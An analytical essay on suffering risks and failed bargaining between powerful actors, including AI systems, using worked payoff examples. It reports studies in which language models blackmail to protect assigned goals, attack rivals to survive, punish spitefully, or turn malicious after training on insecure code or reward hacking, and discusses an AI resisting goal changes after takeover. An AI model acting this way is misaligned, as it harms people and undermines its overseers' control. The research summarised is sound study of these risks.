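Most past wars and tyrannies, however terrible, were neither suffering risks nor extinction risks. Bostrom considers a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade an endurable global disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. He says the same of a limited nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, because it wouldn't permanently destroy humanity's potential. A failed bargain can therefore be terrible for millions of people without being either kind of risk.

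### Why survival can make an s-risk more likely

Extinction closes off nearly all the good futures humanity could have had, along with the terrible ones it could have created. Althaus and Gloor compare efforts to prevent extinction to buying tickets in a lottery whose outcomes are all possible futures. A few tickets lead to something like utopia, some to great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and some to suffering on an unprecedented scale.

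Suppose the chance of extinction is 20%, and an s-risk comes true in 1% of the futures in which humanity survives. If extinction itself causes no further suffering, the overall chance of an s-risk coming true is 0.8%. A measure that halves the risk of extinction and changes nothing else raises this to 0.9%. The chance rises only because humanity is more likely to survive, since the futures in which it survives are no worse than before.

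Most measures would have other effects too. If a measure also made survivors more cooperative, and so cut the share of terrible futures from 1% to 0.7%, the overall chance of a terrible future would fall to 0.63%. Althaus and Gloor think that greater global stability plausibly helps in both ways, as may some work on AI safety. They are more worried about disaster shelters, which could save humanity, but the people who rebuilt civilisation afterwards might have worse values and fall into worse arms races. In Daniel's opposite example, an AI system that shut itself down after 1,000 years would prevent very long-lasting suffering but do little to prevent extinction.

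Extinction also may not end the danger. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI system that killed everyone could keep developing technology and harm animals or digital minds in the process. If such a system were more likely than a surviving humanity to create vast suffering, preventing it from taking over would reduce both risks. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers suffering and extinction together partly because measures against one may increase the other. The AI example suggests that we have to check each measure for this effect.

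### How an s-risk could come about

Researchers usually sort s-risks by the role agents play in them. An s-risk is incidental if the suffering is a side effect of an agent's actions, agential if an agent causes it on purpose, and natural if it happens without any agent's intervention.

Factory farming is the usual precedent for an incidental s-risk. Hardly anyone wants animals to suffer, but people want cheap meat, and producers now kill about 70 billion land animals a year. Something similar could happen with digital workers. Suppose the cheapest program for some job learns from its mistakes through something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot stove. Its owners make billions of copies because it works well, and they either don't notice the pain or don't care enough to pay for a different design. DiGiovanni says it is unclear how hard it would be to build minds that do the same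 work with little or no suffering. If it were very easy, this s-risk would be unlikely by default, since even slight concern would prevent it.

Making AI systems do what people want would not necessarily help prevent suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that systems aligned with society's present values could preserve its neglect of suffering and even make it permanent.

Agential s-risks include suffering that a cruel ruler inflicts for its own sake, excessive punishment, and suffering that one side in a conflict creates to gain an advantage. Cruelty is a rare motive, but DiGiovanni cites psychological research finding that sadism tends to occur alongside narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation. People who enjoy causing pain may therefore be unusually inclined to seek power and unusually good at getting it. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites Hitler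 and Stalin as examples of the harm such people can do. Advanced technology could let such a ruler do more harm and stay in power much longer.

An AI system could also end up with the goal of causing suffering although nobody intended it. This could happen through a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in giving the system good values. Suppose they want it to maximise happiness minus suffering, but a mistake reverses the sign. The system would then maximise suffering minus happiness, and the developers would already have taught it to recognise suffering. A system mistakenly given the goal of making paperclips would not pursue suffering for its own sake. Another near miss would be a system that values conscious minds but has a badly wrong idea of what makes them happy.

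Engineers have accidentally reversed an AI system's goal before, with very little at stake. OpenAI researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people had rated poorly, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. For such a mistake to cause an s-risk, developers would have to overlook it until the system was too powerful to correct. A system that does the opposite of what they want should be easy to notice if they test it beforehand.

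According to Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, in some near misses, promoting your values more successfully makes the future worse by those same values. For example, if developers had taught the system to care about insects as well as people, reversing the sign of its goals would give it many more victims. Better alignment could also increase the danger for a while by turning systems that are indifferent to suffering into ones that are almost aligned.

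In a natural s-risk, no agent causes the suffering. If life has evolved on many planets, many of them may be full of animals that starve or die of disease, as wild animals do on Earth. A civilisation that could help might not care, might have other priorities, or might fear making things worse. If it had put the animals there itself, by seeding lifeless planets, the s-risk would be incidental. DiGiovanni warns that to relieve suffering on other planets, our descendants would have to settle space, which would also give them the means to cause suffering on a much larger scale.

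### Digital minds and space settlement

The claim that future suffering could be astronomical in scale depends largely on two assumptions, that computers could run minds that suffer and that civilisation will expand into space. Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future show how much each assumption matters. If a billion people lived on Earth for a billion years, it would support at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length, or about 10¹⁸ years of life. If humans also settled the reachable universe, there could be at least 10³⁴ years of life, and if most future minds ran on computers, at least 10⁵⁴. Bostrom uses these numbers to show how much we would lose by going extinct, but they also show how many beings could suffer if the future went badly.

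The two assumptions can partly replace each other. Bostrom cites an estimate that very advanced computers powered by a single star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and he assumes that a human brain performs 10¹⁷. On these figures, one star could run 10²⁵ minds at once, which is the number of unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example. A civilisation that never left the solar system could in principle create suffering on that scale, although it would need technology far beyond ours to capture the Sun's energy.

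Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could suffer. Functionalists believe that a mind depends on how a system processes information, so they think a computer that processed it in the right way would have feelings. Other philosophers think feelings depend on something about living bodies that a computer would only simulate. According to Daniel, most theories of mind that philosophers hold today allow that a machine could in principle be sentient. Baumann (2017) thinks most experts accept the possibility, but says it is "by no means a certainty". DiGiovanni calls the claim philosophically controversial.

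If some machines could suffer, we might not be able to tell which. Baumann notes that we have no reliable way to detect sentience, especially in systems very unlike a human brain. Today's language models learned from human writing, so they can describe pain fluently whether or not they feel any, and what they say about themselves is poor evidence either way. Daniel worries that the first sentient machines may not be able to use language at all, and that people may make them suffer without noticing.

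If machines cannot feel anything, a future populated only by them would contain no suffering. Bostrom describes a rich and capable civilisation of unconscious machines, which he would count as an existential catastrophe because there would arguably be nobody to enjoy the wealth. The possibility that machines cannot feel weakens Daniel's claim that people already worried about AI need not assume any further technology to worry about s-risks. An AI system that felt nothing could still kill everyone, but neither it nor its copies could be victims of an s-risk.

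The doubts about space are more practical. Baumann expects space settlement to become feasible if technology keeps advancing, but treats whether many people will want it as a separate question. 80,000 Hours thinks our descendants will probably settle space in some sense if humanity survives. If they settled it without digital minds, the victims would have to be biological, such as people under an interplanetary tyranny or wild animals on planets that people had seeded with life. DiGiovanni suspects that future civilisations would have relatively weak incentives to create biological life on a large scale, although people who value untouched nature for its own sake might still do it.

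Althaus and Gloor reply to doubts about particular scenarios by pointing out that there are many of them. Ten scenarios with a 1% chance each would give a total chance of almost 10% if they were independent. But many of the scenarios require digital minds that can suffer, so they are not independent. The combined probability of the scenarios that require such minds cannot be higher than the probability that such minds will exist, however many scenarios we list.

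## How conflict could produce suffering and not only death

When two powerful actors fail to agree, they may destroy resources, as A and B do when they go to war over their 100 square kilometres. They may also lose out without fighting, for instance if each refuses to share technology the other needs. They may kill everyone, or one of them may make other beings suffer on purpose. A single failure can have several of these results, but people who put preventing suffering first will not regard them all as equally bad. If a war made an empty galaxy useless, anyone who hoped to fill it with happy people would lose a great deal, but nobody would suffer there.

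Wars cause suffering as a side effect, through wounds, hunger and grief, but much of it ends when the fighting stops or the victims die. Deliberate suffering on the scale of an s-risk requires more than a failed bargain. Beings who can suffer must exist, or someone must be able to create them. Some actor must also have a reason to hurt them instead of killing or ignoring them, and the power to do so on a vast scale without being stopped. It might hurt them to gain leverage over a rival, or because it wants them to suffer. Two AI systems that wanted only energy could fight a ruinous war without either reason. Neither would want anyone to suffer, and neither could gain leverage by hurting a third party, because the other would give up no energy to prevent it.

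### How a threat ends in harm

Suppose A learns that B cares about suffering wherever it occurs. A demands 20 square kilometres of B's land and threatens to make a vast number of beings suffer if B refuses. B would consider that suffering as bad as losing 100 square kilometres, and carrying out the threat would be as bad for A as losing 5 square kilometres.

| What happens | A's gain or loss | B's gain or loss |
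|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| B gives in | +20 | −20 |
| B refuses and A does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses and A carries out the threat | −5 | −100 |

The last row is an executed threat. Both sides would have been better off if A had never made the threat, and A would have been better off still if B had given in. Clifton counts executed threats as a form of inefficiency, like war, because the threatener has to spend resources to cause the harm and may face retaliation or legal action. The victims, who may have had no part in the dispute, appear in the table only through B's concern for them.

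B's concern for all suffering makes it an unusually easy target, because A can create minds on its own computers and hurt them there, where B cannot protect them. If B cared only about its own land, A would have to get past B's defences to hurt it. B could escape the threat by ceasing to care about suffering, but it would then give up what it was trying to protect. Designers could try to avoid this dilemma by giving an AI system a surrogate goal, which is a harmless extra goal for others to threaten instead.

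### Why carry out a threat that has failed?

Once B has refused, A loses 5 by carrying out the threat and gains no land. A rational threatener would therefore back down unless it had committed itself beforehand or stood to gain from later targets.

A can gain on average by binding itself to a threat. If A thinks B will give in with probability *q*, an irrevocable threat is worth 20*q* − 5(1 − *q*), or 25*q* − 5, to A, which is positive whenever *q* is above one fifth. At *q* = 0.25 the threat is worth 1.25 to A, even though A expects to carry it out three times out of four. B's expected loss is 80. The less A loses by causing the suffering, the less likely B has to be to give in for A to gain on average from the threat. If A lost only 1, a 5% chance would be enough.

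Reputation can have the same effect without any binding commitment. Suppose A plans to make ten more irrevocable threats like this one to other targets. Each time a target gives in, A gains 20 and saves the 5 it would have spent on the harm. If carrying out today's threat makes each later target 3 percentage points more likely to give in, doing so is worth 10 × 0.03 × 25 = 7.5 to A, more than the 5 it costs.

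B may refuse because it has misjudged A. B loses 20 by giving in and 100 if A carries out the threat, so refusing is better for B if it thinks the chance that A will act is less than one in five. A may also have misjudged B, and committed itself because it expected the threat to frighten B. Different priors can also make a threat fail, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that they could lead an agent to carry out a threat that its target did not believe. Misjudgement alone explains why the threat failed, but A has a reason to carry it out only if it also has a commitment or an audience.

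DiGiovanni points out that an AI system at risk of causing suffering this way has an incentive to avoid it, because everyone is worse off afterwards. This is true of a threatener who took a risk that failed, but one who acted to impress others may not regret it.

### Refusing to give in

B could announce that it will never give in to threats. If A believes this, *q* falls to zero, and making an irrevocable threat would leave A 5 worse off. The policy works against an opportunist who hears about it in time and wants only the land.

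A commitment to refuse works less well against other threateners. If A has already committed to carrying out its threat, B's refusal leads straight to the harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses this clash between "never give into threats" and "always carry out threats" to illustrate how two default strategies can lead to conflict. A may also doubt that B will keep its word. If A still sees a 10% chance that B will relent, the threat is no longer worth making if A would lose 5 by carrying it out, but it is worth making if A would lose only 1. A threatener that mainly wants to influence its next ten targets will still gain 7.5 by acting, even if it knows that B will refuse. And if A enjoys hurting B, it may cause the suffering whatever B does.

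B therefore has to weigh the threats its policy would prevent against those that would be carried out because of it. If B would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if A carried out the threat, refusing is better as long as the chance that A acts anyway is below 20%. If B considers the harm as bad as losing 10,000, that limit falls to 0.2%. Giving in also invites further demands, and if B expected to give in ten times, the limit would rise to 2%. A general rule never to give in is therefore hardest to justify when the possible suffering is greatest, although people with that much at stake are also the most attractive targets.

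### Actors that want others to suffer

So far A has treated suffering as a means. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. Spite can be a general wish to harm others, vengefulness towards those who have wronged the agent or broken a norm, or hatred of a particular group. An agent that punishes only to deter future wrongdoing isn't spiteful under this definition.

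Spite makes conflict more likely because harm to a rival partly makes up for one's own losses. In the first territorial example, each country expected 30 from war and would accept any larger share of the land. Suppose each subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. Each then needs at least 43⅓ square kilometres to prefer peace, and the bargaining range shrinks from 40 to about 13. If each cared as much about the other's loss as about its own gain, only a 50–50 split would remain. The range is wider when war is more destructive. If the fighting did 150 worth of damage to each side, two countries with the milder degree of spite would still prefer any division that gave both something to war.

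Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* adds an appetite for risk to the list of dangerous preferences. War usually makes an agent's eventual share of resources more uncertain, so an agent that likes risk will fight when a cautious one would settle. Clifton's unforgiving agents, which accept only their preferred settlement, also belong on the list. These preferences increase suffering in different ways. An appetite for risk makes war more likely but gives nobody a reason to torture. Spite makes war more likely and also gives agents a reason to torture, while an unforgiving agent may continue a punishment long after it could achieve anything.

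General spite is rare in people, but vengefulness is common. Many people feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require, and DiGiovanni infers from the long history of these feelings that they could persist far into the future. Macé and colleagues cite a review that found that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take revenge in ways that make no sense as a deterrent. They also note that several belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment. A vengeful system could also punish a wrong that nobody committed, if it was mistaken about what happened. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists mistaken observations among the causes of conflict and gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system falsely reported an American missile launch.

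### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues describe several ways in which training might favour spite even if no developer wanted it, including selection on relative performance. Suppose two agents would each score 10, but one can give up 1 point to make its rival lose 3. It would then win 9 to 7. A developer who kept the winner of each contest would favour the aggressor, while one who kept the agent with the highest absolute score across many such contests would favour agents that left their rivals alone. The incentive should be weaker in a large field, because hurting one rival out of a hundred hardly improves an agent's rank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* raises the issue for tournaments in which every strategy plays every other, a common way to look for good strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

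Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are a purer case. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes improving language models' reasoning by having them play such games against themselves. In these games, an agent that wants points behaves identically to one that wants its opponent to lose them, so the rewards cannot favour either motive. Which motive the agent shows elsewhere depends on how it generalises. *SPIRAL* gives no evidence about spite, which it was not designed to study. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers had investigated whether training on constant-sum games, which have the same structure, leads to spite in other settings, but had not yet published the results.

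Spite can also benefit an actor by frightening others. In Chicken, a driver who would gladly crash as long as the other driver crashed too could expect anyone who knew this to swerve. Her spite gives her the same advantage as throwing out her steering wheel would. Training on many games like Chicken might therefore reward a real desire to harm others, provided that opponents could detect it.

A system could also learn vengefulness by imitating people who often retaliate when it does them no good, and it may acquire the motive along with the behaviour. Or training might fail to correct excessive punishment because the punishment never happens. Suppose all the agents in training learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. No agent betrays another, so none is penalised for being too harsh. The first betrayal after training could then set off a punishment that no developer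 had seen.

These are hypotheses about what training might select for. Macé and colleagues say they are not confident that developers could reduce spite in a system whose goals had otherwise gone wrong. They focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve their own, so a spiteful preference that forms early could last.

### Spite and vengeance in today's models

Taylor attributes a preference to a system only if the system acts on it in a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike those in its training. None of the language model experiments described here meets that standard for spite, but several found behaviour that resembles spite.

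In *neuralFOMO* (2025), eight language models chose between options that affected both their own score and an opponent's. In one exchange, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score. When each option had a fixed gap between the two scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose the one that put them furthest ahead of their opponent, and defended the choice on ethical grounds. The researchers suggest that the ethical language may hide a competitive motive. Qwen's sacrifice is better evidence of spite, because a model that always makes the same choice may just be following a rigid rule.

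*Outraged AI* (2025) tested how models and people punish unfair divisions when punishing costs them something. The odds that o3-mini would punish were nearly 12 times as high as for people, and for DeepSeek-R1 they were about 45 times as high. If people punished in half of the cases, the models would punish in about 92% and 98% of them. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models punished much more often once a 15–15 split became 16–14, but only a little more as the split became more unfair, and the cost affected them less than it affected people. Punishing unfairness can be useful, and Taylor warns against confusing enforcing norms with punitiveness, the tendency to punish out of proportion. But an agent that is as ready to punish a trivial offence as a serious one, and is not much deterred by the cost, would be dangerous in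 a dispute over fairness.

An agent that attacks to preserve itself can look spiteful. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), pairs of agents in a simulated world ran short of the energy they needed to survive. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. An agent that attacked gained energy, so it had a selfish reason to attack. None of the other five models attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The percentages look like counts out of six trials, which is too few to say much about any one model.

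Blackmail is the closest thing to the threat mechanism. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) examines earlier tests in which models blackmailed someone to protect a goal given in their instructions, such as "serving American interests". It treats these cases as a conflict between preserving a goal and avoiding a harm, and studies how the goal's importance and the harm's severity affect the model's choice. Like A in the example, the models in such tests use harm as a means, so a system doesn't need to be malicious to make threats.

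Malice can also appear where developers did not expect it. In an experiment by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026 and summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, models trained to write insecure code began to give malicious advice and to claim that AI should enslave humans. In some cases up to half of their answers were misaligned. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to exploit flawed scoring rules on harmless tasks such as writing poetry, and it went on to encourage users to poison their husbands. These results make it more plausible that training could produce cruelty by accident. They don't show a stable wish to cause suffering, since the models trained on insecure code were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well.

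### Doubts about the chain

A threatener usually has simpler options than creating suffering. It could threaten to bomb power stations, seize land or cut off trade, and most rivals would care more about those things than about strangers in pain. Creating suffering is the most effective threat only when a powerful actor cares a great deal about suffering, its rival knows this, and the rival can create it with few resources. These conditions greatly narrow the danger from threats. They are less reassuring if AI systems come to hold strong altruistic values, because those values would make threats to create suffering more effective.

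Threats can cause suffering even if most of them succeed, although a successful threat is never carried out. An actor that could predict its targets perfectly would threaten only those who would give in. It might take a great deal from them, but it would cause no suffering by carrying out threats. As in the earlier example, though, an actor that needs few resources to inflict harm can gain from making threats even when most of its targets refuse. Even if nine targets out of ten gave in, A would still carry out one threat in ten, and each success would encourage it to make more. How much harm threats cause depends on how well the parties predict each other before they commit themselves.

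The chain also depends on six uncertain steps. Computers must be able to run minds that suffer, and rival powers must exist. One of them must care about suffering, another must threaten that power, the target must refuse, and the threatener must then carry out the threat on a vast scale. If each step had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the probability of the whole chain would be about 1.6%. If each had a 20% chance, it would be about 0.006%. We have no good way to choose between such figures. DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents would rather use resources for something other than causing suffering. But technology is increasing how much suffering the exceptional agents could cause.

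Deliberate suffering can also arise in fewer steps. A spiteful system that had won a conflict could hurt its victims without making any threat, and a cruel ruler wouldn't need a failed bargain. These possibilities make deliberate suffering more likely overall, but they also mean preventing bargaining failure would remove only part of the risk.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's judgement

In the overview of its research on AI conflict, the Center on Long-Term Risk says it believes several agential s-risks are among the largest s-risks "in expectation". A risk can be large in expectation and still be unlikely, since a 0.1% chance of 1,000 units of suffering is twice as large in expectation as a 5% chance of 10 units. The Center's main reasons are that conflict, and preferences that encourage conflict, seem to be among the most plausible ways astronomical suffering could arise, and that intelligence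 may not be enough to prevent conflict. It adds that evolution seems to have given some people a wish to harm others, and that some AI training may exert similar pressures.

The overview gives no probabilities. It assumes catastrophic conflict between AI systems is likely enough to worry about, and acknowledges that some very smart people disagree. It also leaves open how a preference for harming others would lead to suffering on a vast scale, though the ranking depends most on that step. The ranking is therefore an informed judgement, by people who have studied these scenarios for years, about which look worst, and others could reasonably give it much less weight.

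The Center on Long-Term Risk is still mainly concerned with deliberate suffering, but it now treats conflict as one of several possible sources. Taylor's agenda concentrated on suffering that AI systems create deliberately during conflict. The *Model Persona Research Agenda*, which replaced it in 2026, also covers systems that might be inclined to cause suffering outside conflict, and gives more attention to spite, sadism and punitiveness. It studies personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together in a language model, partly because they may help to explain how narrow training leads to broad malice. The new agenda says that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, so it looks for findings that would be useful in many scenarios. By August 2026 the Center described its work as covering both harmful tendencies in AI systems and failures of cooperation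 between them.

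## Why a focus on suffering changes the weight of bargaining failure

Two people can agree on how likely a bargain is to fail and what would follow, but disagree about which failure to worry about most. One may worry most about extinction, because it would prevent everything good that people could still do and enjoy. The other may worry more about a much less likely conflict in which someone carries out threats to create suffering. They disagree because they weigh suffering against happiness differently, or because only one of them thinks it is good when happy people come into existence.

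### Four views about suffering and happiness

Classical utilitarians judge an outcome by its total happiness minus its total suffering, weighing the two equally. They count creating a happy person as a gain, just like making an existing person happier. They therefore see extinction as an enormous loss if the future would otherwise be large and happy.

Other people give suffering more weight. If an outcome contains happiness *H* and suffering *S*, they value it at *H* − *kS*, where *k* is the amount of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. A classical utilitarian has a *k* of 1. Althaus and Gloor call this number a person's normative exchange rate. The rate means little until we fix the units, and DiGiovanni suggests using the intensity of an experience or the energy a brain spends on it. We can also compare people without any units. If one person would accept an extra case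 of kidney stones in return for a thousand extra experiences of falling in love, and another would not, the second person's ethics are more suffering-focused.

People who give suffering lexical priority think no amount of happiness can make up for it. They compare outcomes by their suffering first and consider happiness only to break a tie, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. They can limit this priority to extreme suffering, such as torture, so that a headache doesn't outweigh a lifetime of joy.

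The Asymmetry is the view that it is bad to create someone whose life will contain more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create someone whose life will contain more happiness than suffering. People who accept it need not give extra weight to the suffering of those who already exist.

### How the weight changes which failure matters most

Suppose two powers have a 90% chance of settling a dispute, a 9% chance of fighting a war that kills everyone, and a 1% chance of a conflict in which one side carries out threats to create suffering. These probabilities, and the amounts of happiness and suffering in the table, are invented.

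| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Value if *k* = 1 | Value if *k* = 10 | Value if *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 100 | 1 | 99 | 90 | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict with executed threats | 10 | 50 | −40 | −490 | −4,990 |

For a classical utilitarian, extinction is 99 units worse than a settlement and has a 9% chance, so it contributes 8.91 to the expected loss from failure. The conflict is 139 units worse and has a 1% chance, so it contributes 1.39.

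| *k* | Expected loss from extinction | Expected loss from executed threats | Threats' share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.91 | 1.39 | 13% |
| 10 | 8.10 | 5.80 | 42% |
| 100 | 0 | 49.90 | 100% |

The two dangers contribute equally when *k* is about 14. Someone with a lower *k* should prefer halving the risk of extinction to halving the risk of executed threats, and someone with a higher *k* should prefer the reverse.

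The Asymmetry can have a similar effect without giving suffering any special weight. Suppose the settlement's one unit of suffering consists of minor pains in happy lives. Creating those people is then neutral, so a future with them is no better than an empty one. The conflict's 50 units still count in full if they occur in miserable lives. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because it kills people alive today.

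The total loss grows with *k*, from 10.3 for a classical utilitarian to 49.9 for someone with a *k* of 100. But every other way of preventing suffering also becomes more valuable to her, so the larger loss alone doesn't make bargaining failure a top priority. The shares depend heavily on the probabilities. If extinction had a 9.9% chance and executed threats only 0.1%, the threats' share at a *k* of 10 would drop from 42% to 6%.

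Executed threats can matter a great deal to people who don't focus on suffering. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether groups with different values could trade their way to an excellent future, argues that such threats could destroy most of the future's value even if they used only a small share of its resources. Suppose each unit of resources can produce either one unit of happiness or one unit of suffering. If 1% of resources go into executed threats, someone who weighs suffering 50 times as heavily as happiness (*k* = 50) values the future at 99 − 50 = 49 out of a possible 100. If 40% go into threats, even a classical utilitarian values it at only 60 − 40 = 20.

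The same could happen if there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad. Suppose happy lives can never add more than 100 units of value in total, while each miserable life is as bad as the one before. Once a future has reached the limit, doubling its size adds nothing good but doubles the harm. According to DiGiovanni, many people hold something close to this view, since they think extra happy lives matter less as a population grows but extra miserable lives do not. Forethought acknowledges that it has not studied threats closely, but it recommends trying hard to prevent them even if this requires sacrifices. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that if nobody prevents them, the future could end up "worse than nothing".

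### Settling for half

A focus on suffering can also change which agreement someone should accept. Suppose a safe deal would secure half the gains, with 50 units of happiness and 0.5 units of suffering. If the negotiators hold out for the full settlement, they have a 99% chance of getting it and a 1% chance of the conflict in which threats are carried out.

For a classical utilitarian, the safe deal is worth 49.5 and holding out is worth 97.6. For someone who cares ten times as much about suffering as about happiness (*k* = 10), the gamble of holding out is still much better, at 84.2 compared with 45 for the safe deal. At a *k* of 100, the safe deal is worth nothing and holding out is worth −49.9. The safe deal is better only if *k* is above about 50.

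But at a *k* of 10, the safe deal becomes the better choice once the chance of conflict rises above about 8%, whereas a classical utilitarian should hold out until it is above about 36%. People who accept the Asymmetry would take the safe deal however small the risk, at least if the extra gains consist only of additional happy people.

Torges discusses a similar trade-off in his article on AI developers. He expects people who don't know how much they could gain in total to be more willing to accept any workable agreement, even one that leaves large gains unclaimed, and thinks this probably makes catastrophic failure less likely. In a footnote he adds that this could mean giving up a significant fraction of the resources of space, which some totalists may consider "a tragedy not worth risking". Totalists judge a future by the total well-being in it, so they count the happy people who never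 come to exist as a loss. In the example, a totalist with a *k* of 1 gives up 49.5 by taking the safe deal and avoids an expected loss of only 1.39.

Rivals could exploit a negotiator known for settling this cheaply, just as they could exploit a system that accepted any efficient offer.

### Whether we can influence the far future

These calculations don't show that anyone should prioritize s-risks. DiGiovanni bases the case for prioritizing them on three premises: that the long-term future matters greatly and we can influence it for the better, that reducing intense suffering is among our most important duties, and that the best way to reduce it is to prevent the worst outcomes.

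The argument for the first premise is that most of the beings our actions could affect may not have been born yet. The main objection is that we are clueless about how our actions will affect them. Suppose there is a 10% chance each decade that an unforeseen event will undo the effect of a good deed. The chance that the effect lasts 200 years is then about 12%, and the chance that it lasts 1,000 years is less than one in 30,000. An unforeseen event could also make the effect harmful.

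DiGiovanni replies that some events lock in conditions for a very long time. If we can tell that one lasting condition is more likely to lead to vast suffering than another, we only have to predict which one the world will enter in the near future, not everything that happens afterwards. One such event would be an AI system defeating its rivals, because it would then have reason to keep its goals and prevent people from changing them. This reply applies particularly well to bargaining failure, since two systems that bound themselves to incompatible demands would fix the result at once.

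It is still often unclear which lasting conditions are worse. DiGiovanni thinks work on aligning AI systems with their designers' values could prevent some s-risks, because an uncontrolled system might run vast numbers of suffering minds if they were useful to it. But the same work could give a cruel ruler control of a very powerful tool. He concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be a reliable way to reduce s-risks, although many people consider it the most important safeguard against extinction.

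His other reply is that we can leave the problem to people who will know more, and try to put them in a better position to solve it. For instance, we could promote a norm against actions that risk immense suffering. We would need to predict much less this way, but we would still have to trust that the norm will survive and that people will apply it sensibly.

### Whether the worst cases matter most

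Whether someone who wants to reduce suffering should concentrate on the worst outcomes depends partly on how likely and how severe those outcomes are. In the invented example, the settlement contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units of expected suffering, and the conflict with executed threats contributes 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Ending the ordinary suffering that remains after a settlement would therefore do more good than preventing the conflict, if both were equally feasible. If the conflict caused 200 units of suffering instead of 50, it would contribute 2 units of expected suffering, and preventing it would do more good.

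DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect the real world to be more like the second case. First, future people will probably be willing and able to end many familiar kinds of suffering, such as poverty and congenital disease, without our help. Second, all the suffering we know of is on one planet, so a civilisation that spread through space and created suffering minds could make things far worse. He is less sure that anyone will help wild animals, so a great deal of ordinary suffering could remain even in a good future.

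His argument also requires that a few causes account for much of the suffering we can expect. He compares the opposite case to mental illness. If no single cause explains most mental illness, someone who wants to reduce it may have to choose among treatments for many separate illnesses. Similarly, if future suffering will come from thousands of unrelated sources, preventing conflict between powerful actors would remove only a small part of it.

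The strongest doubt is about probability, since some philosophers think it irrational to let a tiny chance of an enormous harm outweigh a smaller harm that is much more likely. A one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units of suffering has an expected harm of 1,000 units. Someone who goes by expected value should therefore prevent it rather than a certain harm of 100 units, while someone who ignores any chance below one in a million would prevent the certain harm.

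With a cut-off like this, whether we ignore a danger depends on how finely we divide it into scenarios. Ten thousand separate scenarios, each with a chance of one in ten million, add up to a chance of one in a thousand. DiGiovanni answers that s-risks may be probable enough to pass the cut-off, though he accepts that nobody has shown them to be probable. Whatever cut-off we choose, a low probability still makes s-risks a lower priority for anyone who doesn't give suffering an extreme weight.

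People who focus mainly on making good futures better don't necessarily dismiss bad ones. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse explains that he and Will MacAskill left negative futures out of a series of essays to keep its argument focused. He says they don't think such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

### Whether intense suffering comes first

The moral premise is the hardest to defend to people who don't already accept it. DiGiovanni grants that classical utilitarians, and people who value life projects as well as happiness, may reasonably put a flourishing future ahead of s-risks if the risks are improbable enough. Their choice depends on how much happiness and suffering they expect.

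Althaus and Gloor state that preventing extinction is good by a person's own values only if the ratio of happiness to suffering she expects in the future is greater than her exchange rate. In the invented settlement this ratio is 100. They report that notable effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have privately estimated a ratio of a million to one for the real future. If that estimate is right, even someone with a *k* of 1,000 should want humanity to survive.

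They consider the estimate far too high, because being confident of such an extreme ratio would take an enormous amount of evidence, and because technology has so far made life much worse for farmed animals. They add that people tend to overestimate the chances of what they hope for, and that working towards a utopia is more inspiring than thinking about dystopias. These are good reasons to doubt a ratio of a million to one, but they don't establish what the ratio is. People who have spent years studying the worst futures may also have come to overestimate how likely those futures are.

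Some practical reasons to work on preventing suffering don't depend on giving it special moral weight. A very good future needs many things to go right, while avoiding a very bad one may need only a few. Fewer people work on s-risks than on extinction, so some of the easiest ways to help may still be available. But DiGiovanni warns that a problem can be less neglected than it looks if people are already solving it for other reasons. This warning applies to bargaining failure, since governments have always had their own reasons to avoid ruinous wars, but it applies less to the danger that someone will create suffering to pressure a rival.

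### When extinction looks better than a settlement

If *k* is above 100, the settlement in the example is worse than extinction. At *k* = 300, it is worth −200. Many people would take this as proof that such a weight is wrong, because the settlement contains a hundred times as much happiness as suffering.

Classical utilitarians also prefer extinction to some futures, including the conflict in the example, which they value at −40. They disagree with people who put preventing suffering first about how good a future has to be before it is better than extinction. People with lexical views can avoid preferring extinction to the settlement if they give priority only to preventing extreme suffering and the settlement contains only milder kinds. If the settlement left 0.1 units of suffering instead of 1, only someone with a *k* above 1,000 would prefer extinction.

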